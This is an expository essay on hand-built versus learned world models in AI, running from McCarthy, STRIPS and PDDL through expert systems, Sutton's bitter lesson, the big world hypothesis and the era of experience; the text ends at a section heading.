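# Learned and Hand-Built Models of the World in AI Systems

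## What a model of an environment is, and how people write one by hand

In artificial intelligence, a model of an environment is anything that predicts what follows from an action in a given situation. The rules of chess are a model because they determine the next position from the current position and a move. A physics simulator is another, and so is a neural network that has learned from video how a robot's arm moves. A program with a model can plan, which means working out the consequences of several possible actions before taking any of them. People wrote the early models by hand, as rules, logical formulas or equations, and still write many that way. Other models are learned from data or from the program's own trial and error.

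The idea is nearly as old as the field. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) included having an adequate model of the world in their definition of intelligence. They divided the problem of intelligence into an "epistemological" part, which is a representation of the world from which the solution to a problem follows, and a "heuristic" part, which is the mechanism that finds the solution. A model belongs to the first part and planning to the second. They thought most earlier work had gone into the heuristic part.

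### Agents, environments and the Markov decision process

An agent is a system that chooses actions. Its environment is everything outside it that it observes and acts on. For a robot that delivers parcels in an office building, that means the rooms, doors, parcels and people. The state is the set of facts about the environment at one moment that matter for what happens next, such as which room the robot is in. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing.

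Researchers usually put these pieces together as a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ):

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. This is the dynamics.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

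"Markov" means that P depends only on the present state and action. If something in the past still matters, such as how much the robot's battery has drained, the state has to include it.

The agent's aim is a policy with the highest possible value, where the value of a state is the expected sum of future rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. Planning computes this from P and R. For each action it adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the states that may follow, weighted by their probabilities:

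Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. V(s), the value of a state under the best policy, is the largest Q(s, a) over all actions. Since V appears on both sides of the equation, a planner can start with a guess for V and repeat the calculation until the values barely change.

Suppose the robot stands at a door with its parcel, delivery is worth 10, and γ is 0.9. Pushing the door works with probability 0.8 and completes the delivery in one step. Otherwise the robot stays at the door and can push again. The value of pushing until the door opens satisfies V = 0.8 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.2 × V, so V is about 9.8. A detour that takes three steps and always works is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, so the robot should push. If the door opens only one time in five, pushing is worth about 7.1 and the detour is better. The goal is the same in both cases, but the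 better action changes because the door's probabilities in P change.

In practice an agent rarely sees the whole state, so *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) starts from a "partially observable" version of the process. In this version, the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state and has to maintain a belief about the rest.

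An agent can also do without a model. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) separates model-free methods, which use experience to find a policy directly, from model-based methods, which first use it to build a model of transitions and rewards. A model-free robot learns "at this door, push" without representing what pushing does. That can be enough, but the policy is specific to one task. Oh (2026) argues in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that this is the main limitation of model-free methods, because a new reward means learning the policy again from scratch, whereas a model of the dynamics stays usable when the goal changes. But someone has to write an accurate model, or the agent has to learn one. Dyna, a family of designs that Sutton presented in 1990 in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and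 Dynamic Programming*, combines the two approaches by alternating between trial and error in the world and the same kind of learning inside a learned model.

### Forms of hand-built model

Game rules are the simplest case, because the people who write them also decide what exists. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, three of each must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy describes a compact model of the puzzle, which he credits to Saul Amarel. Each state is three digits that count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000, and each crossing subtracts from the digits or adds to them. There are at most 32 states, so a computer can search them all. The puzzle can be solved in eleven crossings.

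A rule base is a looser kind of model, a collection of if-then statements that a program can chain together. People add knowledge to it by writing more rules. For example, McCarthy and Hayes wrote a rule that if a person is at a safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open after the person opens it with that key.

Planning operators are rules that all have the same three parts. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, introduced them for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. A state is a list of logical formulas, such as AT(BOX1, a). (The paper calls this list a "world model", a phrase that now more often means a neural network that predicts future observations.) Each operator has a precondition, which must follow from the list before the operator applies, a delete list of formulas to remove, and an add list of formulas to insert. The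 operator for going through a door requires the robot to be on the floor, next to the door and in one of the two rooms the door connects. It deletes the robot's old position and adds the new room. With such operators, STRIPS found a five-step plan through two doors to a spot in another room. The search took 123 seconds, of which 105 went to proving theorems about which formulas held.

Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, turned the format into a shared language, the Planning Domain Definition Language, so that planners in a competition could work on the same problems. They meant it to express only the "physics" of a domain, with no advice about how to search. A domain file holds the predicates and actions, and a problem file holds the objects, the initial state and the goal. *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* warns beginners that predicates have no intrinsic meaning.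 To a planner, "open" is a string whose meaning comes entirely from the actions that change it and from the initial facts. Any fact missing from the initial list counts as false. For the 2002 competition, Maria Fox and Derek Long added numerical variables and actions that take time, according to *PDDL2.1*, a page from the planning researchers' conference, ICAPS.

A physics simulator uses quantities and equations instead of lists of facts. McCarthy and Hayes wrote a small piece of one as a logical formula. In it, a falling body with height h and upward velocity v will have height h + vt − ½gt² after time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula applies only if the body is falling and the computed height is above zero. Someone has to write further equations to determine whether the body bounces, breaks or rolls when it reaches the ground. A full simulator contains many such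 equations, which a computer applies repeatedly in small time steps.

### A parcel, a door and a plan

A robot and a parcel are in a storeroom. A closed door leads to an office, and the goal is to get the parcel into the office. The robot has one gripper, which it needs for both the parcel and the door handle. Four operators are enough for this task.

| Operator | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
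|---|---|---|---|
| open(d, x, y) | d connects x and y; robot in x; d closed; gripper empty | d open | d closed |
| pick-up(p, x) | robot in x; p in x; gripper empty | robot holds p | p in x; gripper empty |
| go-through(d, x, y) | d connects x and y; robot in x; d open | robot in y | robot in x |
| put-down(p, x) | robot in x; robot holds p | p in x; gripper empty | robot holds p |

In PDDL, where a negated effect does the work of the delete list, going through the door looks like this:

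```
(:action go-through
  :parameters (?d ?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (connects ?d ?x ?y) (robot-in ?x) (open ?d))
  :effect (and (robot-in ?y) (not (robot-in ?x))))
```

A planner can work backwards from the goal. Only put-down adds "parcel in office", and it requires the robot to be in the office holding the parcel. Going through the door puts the robot in the office if the door is open, and picking up the parcel makes the robot hold it. Opening the door requires an empty gripper, and picking up the parcel deletes "gripper empty", so the robot has to open the door first. The only possible four-step order is therefore open, pick-up, go-through, put-down.

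The plan is correct in the sense that the goal follows from the operators. Whether it works in a building is another matter. In an early technical note, Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, asked readers to keep the operator, which changes a description during planning, apart from the routine that actually moves the robot. A real door does several things that these operators omit:

- It sticks in damp weather, and the robot pushes without result.
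- Someone stands behind it, so that opening it fails, or succeeds and hurts them.
- The caretaker locks it on Sundays.
- A spring pulls it shut while the robot goes back for the parcel.

### The qualification problem

Damp wood, a person in the way and a Sunday lock can all affect whether "open" succeeds, but the operator has no precondition for any of them. Adding three preconditions would cover these cases, but not a handle that comes off. McCarthy called this the qualification problem and illustrated it with a rowboat. A rowboat can be used to cross a river only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and fit each other, and however long the list of conditions grows, someone can think of another. A long list also makes the rule nearly useless, because a program would have to verify every condition before it could conclude that the boat works. He and Hayes had described the same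 problem in 1969, using a telephone call as the example. They listed seven ways the call could fail, including a page torn out of the directory and a wrong entry by the telephone company, and judged it impractical to exclude each one separately.

McCarthy's remedy was to write a single condition, "unless something prevents it", and let the program assume that nothing does. Circumscription is his formal version of that assumption. Let A(P) be the known facts about a property P, for instance "prevents the door from opening", and let Φ be any candidate description of the things that have it. Then:

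[A(Φ) and, for all x, Φ(x) → P(x)] → for all x, P(x) → Φ(x)

In words, if a possibly smaller collection Φ also satisfies the facts, then P covers nothing beyond Φ. When no known fact implies an obstacle, the empty collection satisfies the facts, so the program concludes that nothing prevents the door from opening. If we add the facts that today is Sunday and that the lock prevents opening on Sundays, the empty collection no longer satisfies the facts, and the program no longer draws that conclusion. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

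This shortens the rules, but someone still has to give the program the missing knowledge about the lock. McCarthy acknowledged that in a puzzle one can assume the text mentions everything relevant, but "in life it is a rule of conjecture".

Probabilities are one alternative, since P in a Markov decision process can hold a single number for "the door fails to open", whatever the cause. McCarthy and Hayes objected that the information needed to assign such numbers is not ordinarily available. That seems right for a program that reasons only from what people have written down, but a robot that has tried the door two hundred times and counted the failures can estimate the probability.

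### The frame problem

The spring causes a different problem. When the robot opened the door, every precondition held and the effect came about, but the plan then relied on the door staying open while the robot picked up the parcel.

McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that a person who looks up a number and dials it will get into conversation. The proof failed because nothing in their formulas implied that the person still had a telephone after consulting the directory. They could add a statement saying so, but with n actions and m changeable facts they might need n × m such statements about what stays the same. They named this the frame problem. The parcel example, with four operators and about six kinds of fact, would need up to 24 statements. Fifty operators and a thousand facts could need 50,000, nearly all of them as obvious as "opening a door does not change the colour of the parcel".

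STRIPS needs no statements about what an action leaves unchanged, because by convention an operator changes only what it lists. The parcel plan relies on this convention to keep "robot holds parcel" true after "go-through", which does not mention the parcel. PDDL has the same convention. A model written as an ordinary program needs almost no extra work to get the same result, since assigning a new value to one variable leaves the others as they were. McCarthy and Hayes pointed to this as one solution.

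Fikes and Nilsson described the convention's drawback two decades later in *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993). They called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and listed the framework's assumptions: one action at a time, actions that take no time, and no change except through the planned actions. A door with a spring violates the last assumption. Their robot, Shakey, often ended up in a state that the planner had not predicted, so they added a monitor. After each step, it looked for facts sufficient for some remaining part of the plan to succeed, and if it found none, it called for a new plan. In the parcel example, the monitor would find the door shut and the gripper full. The new plan would be to put the parcel down, open the door and pick the parcel up again, but by then the spring would have closed the door. The monitor would detect the failure each time, but the robot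 would keep repeating it as long as the operators stayed the same.

### What people can supply and an agent can learn

Writing the door model involved four separate decisions, each of which a person can make or an agent can in principle learn.

1. The vocabulary of states is the set of terms that describe a situation. "Open" and "closed" are one choice for the door, and its angle in degrees is another. In a Markov decision process this is S. Neural world models learn their own vocabulary, in the form of numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning.
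2. The dynamics are what each action does, which is P, or the preconditions and effects of the operators. An agent can keep a human vocabulary and still recover the operators from records of past actions.
3. The goal is R, or in PDDL the goal formula. It can change while everything else stays fixed: the same four operators would serve to bring the parcel back.
4. The boundary of what is relevant settles which parts of the world the model covers at all. The parcel model has no people, no weather and no calendar.

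The boundary has no symbol in the tuple because defining S already sets it. It is also the hardest of the four to correct from inside the model. If the robot tries the door once a day and learns its dynamics by counting, it will find that the door fails one time in seven. This average is accurate, but it is the wrong probability for any given day, and more counting won't correct it unless the state includes the day of the week.

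## The argument for engineering less and learning more

A person can make all four of these decisions for a parcel robot in an afternoon. For a hospital or a computer factory, the same work takes years, and the people who write the rules are usually not the people who know how the place runs. Researchers have given four reasons for having the agent learn more of this itself: writing knowledge down takes too much work, methods that can use more computation eventually perform better, the world is too big for any fixed model, and human knowledge is limited. People often call all four "the bitter lesson", but they rest on different premises, so someone can accept one and reject the rest.

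### Cost: the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

In the 1970s and 1980s, many AI researchers built expert systems, programs that held a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led much of this work, thought such a program's power came much more from its knowledge than from its method of reasoning. Getting the knowledge was also the slowest part of building one, a problem Feigenbaum called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the expert, wrote some rules, ran them on real cases, showed the expert the mistakes and tried again. Experts often could not explain a judgement until they saw a program get it wrong.

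As an argument for learning, it needs three premises:

- A program performs well in a domain only if it holds a lot of knowledge specific to that domain.
- A person has to extract and encode each piece.
- The pieces interact and go out of date, so the work never ends.

If all of them hold, building a model by hand takes more work the larger the domain is and the faster it changes, and at some point it takes less work to get the content from data. The histories of MYCIN, XCON and Cyc give some idea of where that point lies.

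Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford wrote MYCIN, a program that used roughly 500 rules to advise doctors on blood infections and meningitis. One rule identifies a bacterium as a streptococcus, with a certainty of 0.7, from its stain, its shape and its growth in chains. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a blind test in which eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis cases. The specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the Stanford medical faculty. The written rules worked well, but hospitals never took the program into routine care, partly because doctors had to type in answers for about half an hour per consultation and partly because nobody had settled who would be responsible for its mistakes.

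John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote XCON for Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold computers as sets of parts that had to fit together. The program checked each order, added missing components and worked out the layout. It grew from about 750 rules in 1980 to 6,200 in 1987, when Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that about half of the rules changed each year. Digital kept launching products, and each one made some rules wrong. Still, estimates put the savings at tens of millions of dollars a year, so the upkeep was worth the expense for a company with one valuable, well-defined problem.

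Cyc is the strongest evidence for the bottleneck. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to write down common sense, the things everyone knows and no encyclopedia mentions. In 1986 he estimated the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017, after well over 1,000 person-years, Cyc held about 24.5 million rules and assertions and was still unfinished. Lenat's company sold applications of it, but Cyc never reached the stage he had planned, in which it would acquire most new knowledge by reading.

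The argument is stronger for domains that are very large or change quickly than for a bounded one like MYCIN's. It also leaves out the data, computation and people that learning needs. For a small, stable domain, writing rules by hand may well take fewer resources. The second premise has weakened too, because language models can now write rules and programs.

### Scaling: the bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) starts from the premise that the price of computation falls exponentially. Researchers mostly work as if it were constant, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program. Adding that knowledge helps in the short term and is satisfying. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, much more computation becomes available, and search and learning are the two kinds of method that can keep using it. Methods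 built around human knowledge level off, and Sutton thinks they often make programs more complicated and harder to scale.

Sutton's argument depends on the premise that human knowledge and scaling interfere with each other, since falling computation prices alone don't count against human knowledge. Suppose computation doubles every 18 months and a hand-built trick makes a program ten times as efficient. If the program can still use the extra computation, it keeps its tenfold advantage for good, but if the trick stops it from scaling, a program without the trick overtakes it after about five years. Sutton presents this interference as something that tends to happen in practice, not as a necessity.

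Sutton draws his evidence from history. Besides chess and Go, he discusses speech recognition. In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a competition in which many entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of hidden states that produce sounds with certain probabilities. These probabilities can be estimated from recordings. According to Sutton, the statistical methods won, and over the following decades statistics came to dominate language processing. Deep learning then gave much better results with even less human knowledge and even more computation.

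The early history is more mixed than his account suggests. Harpy, the Carnegie Mellon program that did best in 1976, searched one large network of possible utterances, much as one would search a hidden Markov model. But its builders had compiled that network from a hand-written grammar and hand-written pronunciations, so Harpy relied on both general search and human knowledge. The reliance on human knowledge shrank later, when recordings and computers became plentiful.

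Computer vision researchers first looked for edges and for "generalized cylinders", simple solids that a program could combine into a shape. Later they designed SIFT features, descriptions of small image patches that stay nearly the same when the camera turns or moves closer. Neural networks replaced all of these. Sutton says the networks keep only convolution and certain kinds of invariance as hand-built structure. Convolution applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so a network that can detect a cat's ear on the left can also detect one on the right.

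Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught for many years at MIT, raised this exception in his reply to Sutton six days later. In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks (2019) wrote that convolution is human design, and that making a network learn it would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. As an example of what happens when designers leave something out, he described a network for self-driving cars that read a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit. People don't make this mistake, because they see the sign as red in any light, which the network had not learned to do from tens of millions of training images. People could collect and label more images, but they would be putting their own knowledge into the labels, and they also design the architecture, the training procedure and the special chips. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to say that AI succeeds without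 human ingenuity when the ingenuity has only moved to these other tasks.

Brooks is right that it moved, but it matters where. A rule about stop signs helps with stop signs, while a better learning algorithm helps with everything people train with it. Sutton has since said that his lesson was never against clever algorithms, only that they should scale with computation and not with human input (in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with him and his former student Khurram Javed). Later results also weakened Brooks's convolution example. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained networks that cut an image into patches and had almost no other knowledge of images built in. These did worse than convolutional networks with about a million training images but as well or better with hundreds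 of millions, which suggests that the built-in structure was valuable while data were scarce.

The "no free lunch" theorems show that the built-in part cannot shrink to nothing. Suppose the parcel robot describes each attempt at a door by whether the weather is damp, whether it is Sunday and whether someone stands behind the door. These three yes-or-no facts make eight kinds of situation, and the robot has seen seven of them. Exactly two rules fit what it has seen. Under one the door opens in the eighth situation, and under the other it stays shut. If every rule is equally likely, any prediction about the eighth situation is right half the time, whatever the learning method. With k unseen situations, 2ᵏ rules fit the data, and accuracy on the unseen situations, averaged over those rules, is still one half. David Wolpert proved the general result for learning in 1996, and a year later he and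 William Macready proved a similar one for search.

A learner therefore needs some assumption about which rules are more likely. The theorems set no minimum on how specific that assumption must be, so "simpler rules are more likely" may be enough. This assumption holds in many environments, since a world in which every rule was equally likely would have no regularities to learn or write down. At MIT in May 2026, Sutton described his goal as an agent whose mind "contains nothing specific to the world", according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). If he meant this literally, the theorems rule it out for an agent that is supposed to learn well, but they allow it if he meant only that the mind contains nothing about doors, faces or grammar.

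Critics have also questioned the premise about falling prices. Brooks pointed out in 2019 that Moore's law was slowing down, and that a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for computation while a human brain needs 20. According to an early 2026 essay on the economics site Econlib, scaling has worked, but energy and data limit how far it can go, and human insight has shifted from encoding intelligence to steering systems that learn. The computation used in AI kept growing after 2019, but much of the growth came from spending. Private AI investment in the US could exceed $100 billion a year, according to the same essay. Spending is a weaker basis for a long-run law than falling prices, because budgets can't double forever.

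Hand-built structure can also save a great deal of computation. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), wrote a program with no neural network for ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The program uses hand-written pattern-matchers to guide a search for short programs that explain the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles at $0.000035 each. They consider this comparable to the top three contest scores of 2025, which were on a different set of puzzles, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. Combined with the previous year's winning neural system, the program reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. The largest commercial models score much higher and cost far more to run, which supports both Sutton's prediction about which methods win when money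 is unlimited and Brooks's point that someone has to pay for the computation.

### Size: the big world hypothesis

Sutton thinks an agent would be unable to finish learning even if computation were unlimited and energy were no longer a problem. Javed and Sutton explain why in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They suppose that in many problems the world is far larger than the agent, so the agent can neither observe the whole state nor represent the best action for every state. One reason is that the world contains other agents. Javed says that two equally complex agents can't hold complete models of each other, and that building larger agents doesn't help because the others grow too. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the theory of AI agents, notes that the world also contains the agent itself. An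 exact model of the world would therefore have to include a model of the agent as big as the whole agent.

Any model is then an approximation, and the best one depends on where the agent is. Suppose the parcel robot works in a building with a thousand doors and can remember how only fifty of them behave. It should remember the fifty on its current floor and overwrite them when it moves to another. If it stops learning after a month on the ground floor, it won't know how the doors upstairs behave, however well it learned the ones below.

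A world is big in this sense only if its dynamics are too complicated to write down compactly. Having many states is not enough, since chess has more positions than any computer can list but its rules fit on a page. Dynamics that complicated are plausible for other people's minds or the wear in a motor, but many things that people automate have simpler ones.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) expressed the idea mathematically in *The World Is Bigger!*. Their environment can carry out any computation. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. The agent is a finite part of the environment, so its capacity is always smaller than the environment's. They defined a goal called interactivity, which favours behaviour that becomes increasingly complex while staying predictable from the agent's own past. They showed that an agent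 pursuing this goal does worse if it stops learning. In their experiments, ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while simpler linear ones did better as their size increased.

The agent's capacity is limited because the agent is part of its environment. Whether it needs to keep learning also depends on its goal, and the authors chose a goal that rewards continual change. A robot with fifty doors and a fixed job could reasonably learn the doors and stop. When the hypothesis appeared, there was also no established way to test it. According to *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), extra capacity in a suitable test environment should never bring diminishing returns, and the best agent of any finite size should never stop learning. The paper offers only an illustration of such an environment.

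A more basic problem with using the size argument against human engineering is that it applies to every fixed model. A neural network frozen after training is in the same position as a rule base that nobody updates. XCON, by contrast, kept up with its changing world because people rewrote half of it every year. The size argument implies that models must keep changing, but concluding that agents should learn them also requires the cost argument.

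When interviewers at Sequoia Capital objected that self-driving car companies train very effectively in simulators, Javed asked how many engineers had built the simulation and how often they had corrected it after comparing it with real roads. Building a simulator by hand works for problems worth a large team. For other problems, he would like the agent to learn from a simulator that it builds from its own experience and corrects when a prediction fails.

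### Source: the era of experience

A model built from human knowledge contains only what people know, even if someone keeps it up to date. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) starts from this limit. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind. He and Sutton argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many important tasks but probably no better than that, that the best human data will soon be used up, and that new theorems or technologies are by definition missing from those data. An agent's own interactions, however, produce more data for as long as it runs, and better data as it improves.

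"Welcome to the Era of Experience" cites AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. The paper also describes a hypothetical agent trained on the human reasoning of its time, which would have explained a physical problem by spirits five thousand years ago and by Newtonian mechanics three hundred years ago. People had to make predictions and run experiments to get from one way of thinking to the next.

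Experience can replace human judgement only if the environment shows how well the agent did. Silver and Sutton call such signals grounded rewards. If an expert scores a cake recipe just by reading it, the agent can't discover a cake that the expert underrates, but it can if someone eats the cake and reports how it tasted. Silver and Sutton also want agents to plan with a learned world model. A health assistant, for example, would predict how a suggestion to join a gym would change someone's sleep and heart rate, and correct its model when the prediction turned out wrong.

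Sutton counts large language models, which learn to predict human text, both for and against his lesson. They are the most successful product of scaling, but they also take in more human knowledge than any expert system did. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Patel disagreed because he thought predicting so much text requires a model of the world, and he asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton said this was possible in principle but had turned out badly in every earlier case, and guessed that people get locked into the approach based on human knowledge.

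The evidence so far favours Patel on the second point. AlphaProof began with human proofs, and the other success that Silver and Sutton mention, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, started with a model trained on human text and then applied reinforcement learning. Systems that combine human data with reinforcement learning have kept improving quickly since 2025. By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed did not object to any amount of training in advance. They object to the weights no longer changing once people start using the model.

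AlphaProof also had the advantage, which most agents lack, of a proof checker that applies exact rules written by people and can test without risk whether a step is valid. Sutton made the same point about games and mathematics, where "we know the model". He even said that no system has yet learned a model and then planned with it, though he expected counterexamples, and MuZero is an obvious one. Javed narrowed the claim to models whose abstractions the agent has found for itself.

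Outside such settings, experience is slow and the choice of reward is difficult. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a drug still needs real trials, which take time. They propose that users state a goal in words and that a learned function turn it into measurable signals. Users would then correct those signals if the agent pursued the wrong thing, though Silver and Sutton admit that this gives no guarantee. So of the four decisions in building a model, the choice of goal remains at least partly with people.

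Both of them started companies in 2026 to pursue this. Silver's departure from Google DeepMind became public in January, when Kahn reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026) that he was founding Ineffable Intelligence. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, says in *Ineffable Intelligence* that the company aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, without relying on human data. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its hardware, as Adshead reported in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (2026). By September it was valued at $5 billion and had six new "cofounders", according to Kahn in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026).

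Sutton left Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab with Javed. He wants an agent that keeps learning on about 20 watts, the power a human brain uses, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. So he shares Brooks's worry about energy, and he proposes to address it with a different kind of learning. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, he says that current deep learning is "weak and inefficient" and needs new ideas more than further adjustments.

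The abstract of his 2025 talk, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, gives the plan in five steps. For the parcel robot they might go like this:

1. The agent constructs a feature from its observations, such as one that is high when a door stands open.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature high.
3. It learns an option, meaning a routine of many small movements, that achieves this.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts the situation the robot will be in afterwards.
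5. It plans with that model, in steps like "open the door" instead of single movements.

The result would be close to the operators that Fikes and Nilsson wrote by hand, except that the agent would have found the vocabulary and effects itself and would keep revising them. All of this requires networks that can learn new things for years without losing old ones. According to The Tech, Sutton said at MIT that researchers don't have such networks yet, and that this is the main reason he can't show large-scale examples.

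### What the four arguments establish

Where computation and data both keep growing, methods that learn have usually overtaken methods that depend on what people wrote into them, and together the arguments make it reasonable to expect this to continue. The condition about data matters because cheaper chips don't give a robot more attempts at a door. If it gets ten attempts a day, a person can save it weeks by telling it that the door is locked on Sundays.

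The cases behind the bitter lesson do not prove that prior structure is useless. Sutton generalises from a handful of cases that he chose, and he does not specify how long learned methods take to overtake hand-built ones. XCON was profitable for years, and anyone who had waited for a learned replacement would have forgone those profits. The no-free-lunch theorems also show that some structure must be present before learning starts. How much is worth building in depends on how much data the agent can get, how fast its environment changes and whether the structure will hinder the agent later.

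## Environments that come without a usable model

Unlike a chess program, a robot in a kitchen or an agent that runs a shop has no exact rules to plan with. An environment is closed if it has fixed rules, a fixed set of actions and a definite goal, and open if it lacks at least one of these. Even some closed environments come without a model that an agent could plan with, and the reason people can't just write one differs between environments.

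### What can be missing

Folding a towel is a closed task with unknown dynamics. Physicists know the general laws, and a programmer can write a simulator that treats the towel as a grid of small masses joined by springs. With 30 masses along each side, the state has 5,400 numbers, because each of the 900 masses needs three for position and three for velocity. A computer can handle that, but someone also has to supply constants for the cloth's bending stiffness and the friction between its layers. These depend on the fabric, how often it has been washed and whether it is damp. A small error at the first crease can put the next fold in the wrong place.

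Contact and fluids are also hard to model. When a robot pushes a box across a table, the box turns left or right depending on where its underside presses hardest, which no camera can see. The equations for fluids have been known since the nineteenth century, but a computer can need hours to solve them in enough detail to simulate one splash. Simulators exist for all of these, but agents trained in them often do worse in the real world. Roboticists call this difference the sim-to-real gap. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) says that scientific simulations have the same gap, because real experiments contain complications that nobody modelled.

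With a patient, much of the state is hidden. Doctors see a temperature, a blood pressure and some laboratory values, while the effect of a drug depends on which bacterium is present and how fast the liver breaks the drug down. An agent's belief b gives each possible state a probability, and the agent revises it after every action a and observation o:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Here O(o | s′) is the probability of observing o in state s′, and the sum runs over all previous states s. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose a patient has a fever after an operation, and an infection and a drug reaction are equally likely causes. The doctors give an antibiotic, and the fever falls within a day. If that happens in 70% of infected patients and in 30% of the others, whose fever passes by itself, the probability of an infection rises only from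 50% to 70%.

Writing this model by hand requires those percentages for conditions that nobody observes directly. Hospital records are of limited help because doctors choose treatments based on the patient's condition. If they give the stronger drug to sicker patients, the records will show more deaths among people who took it, even if it saves lives.

Markets and offices contain people who react to the agent. Suppose a shop's accurate records show that past 10% price cuts raised sales by 30%. A rival ignored those cuts but matches the next one, and sales hardly move. In a 1976 critique of economic forecasting, the economist Robert Lucas argued that people change their behaviour when a policy changes, so relationships measured under the old policy may not hold under the new one. Similarly, if an office assistant moves any meeting marked "flexible", colleagues notice and stop using the mark.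 A complete model would have to include what other people believe about the agent, and Javed's argument that equally complex agents can't fully model each other applies here too.

In a home, it is hard even to decide what the model should represent. A robot told to tidy the living room finds a heap of plastic bricks, which may be rubbish to one parent and a half-finished castle to a child. The glass on the table may hold someone's contact lenses. A programmer can add "castle" and "lenses" to the model's vocabulary, but the next home will contain something else that the vocabulary lacks. The goal is also vague, because the family may only discover what they meant by "tidy" when they see the result. In a business, the possible actions are hard to specify too, since nobody can list everything a company could sell.

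Finally, the rules can change. A person can copy the exact written rules for customs forms into a program that fills them in, but the code becomes wrong when the government changes a tariff. Learned models have the same problem, because old experience becomes misleading. Suppose the parcel robot has opened a door on 190 of 200 attempts when the caretaker changes the lock. After ten failures in a row, a simple count still puts the robot's chance of success at about 90%. The robot needs a way to notice the change and discount what it learned before.

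### Environments with a complete model or an exact checker

A program that plays a board game can try any move in its own copy of the game. A system that writes proofs in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, can try out steps almost as freely. Each point in a proof has a list of statements still to prove. A command either changes the list in an exactly defined way or produces an error, and the proof is correct when the list is empty. Code gives slightly less exact feedback. Running a program shows what it does, and tests compare its output with what someone expected, but a program can pass every test and still fail on a case nobody thought of.

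In all three, an agent can make a million attempts without breaking anything and find out after each one whether it worked. But Lean can verify only that a proof establishes a formal statement, and a mathematician has to judge whether that statement captures the original question.

AI advanced very fast in such environments during 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model also set a record on a mathematics index kept by the research group Epoch AI, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling with the card-based strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over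 90% of runs at its base difficulty. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was proved with AI.

### Paid work that people have to judge

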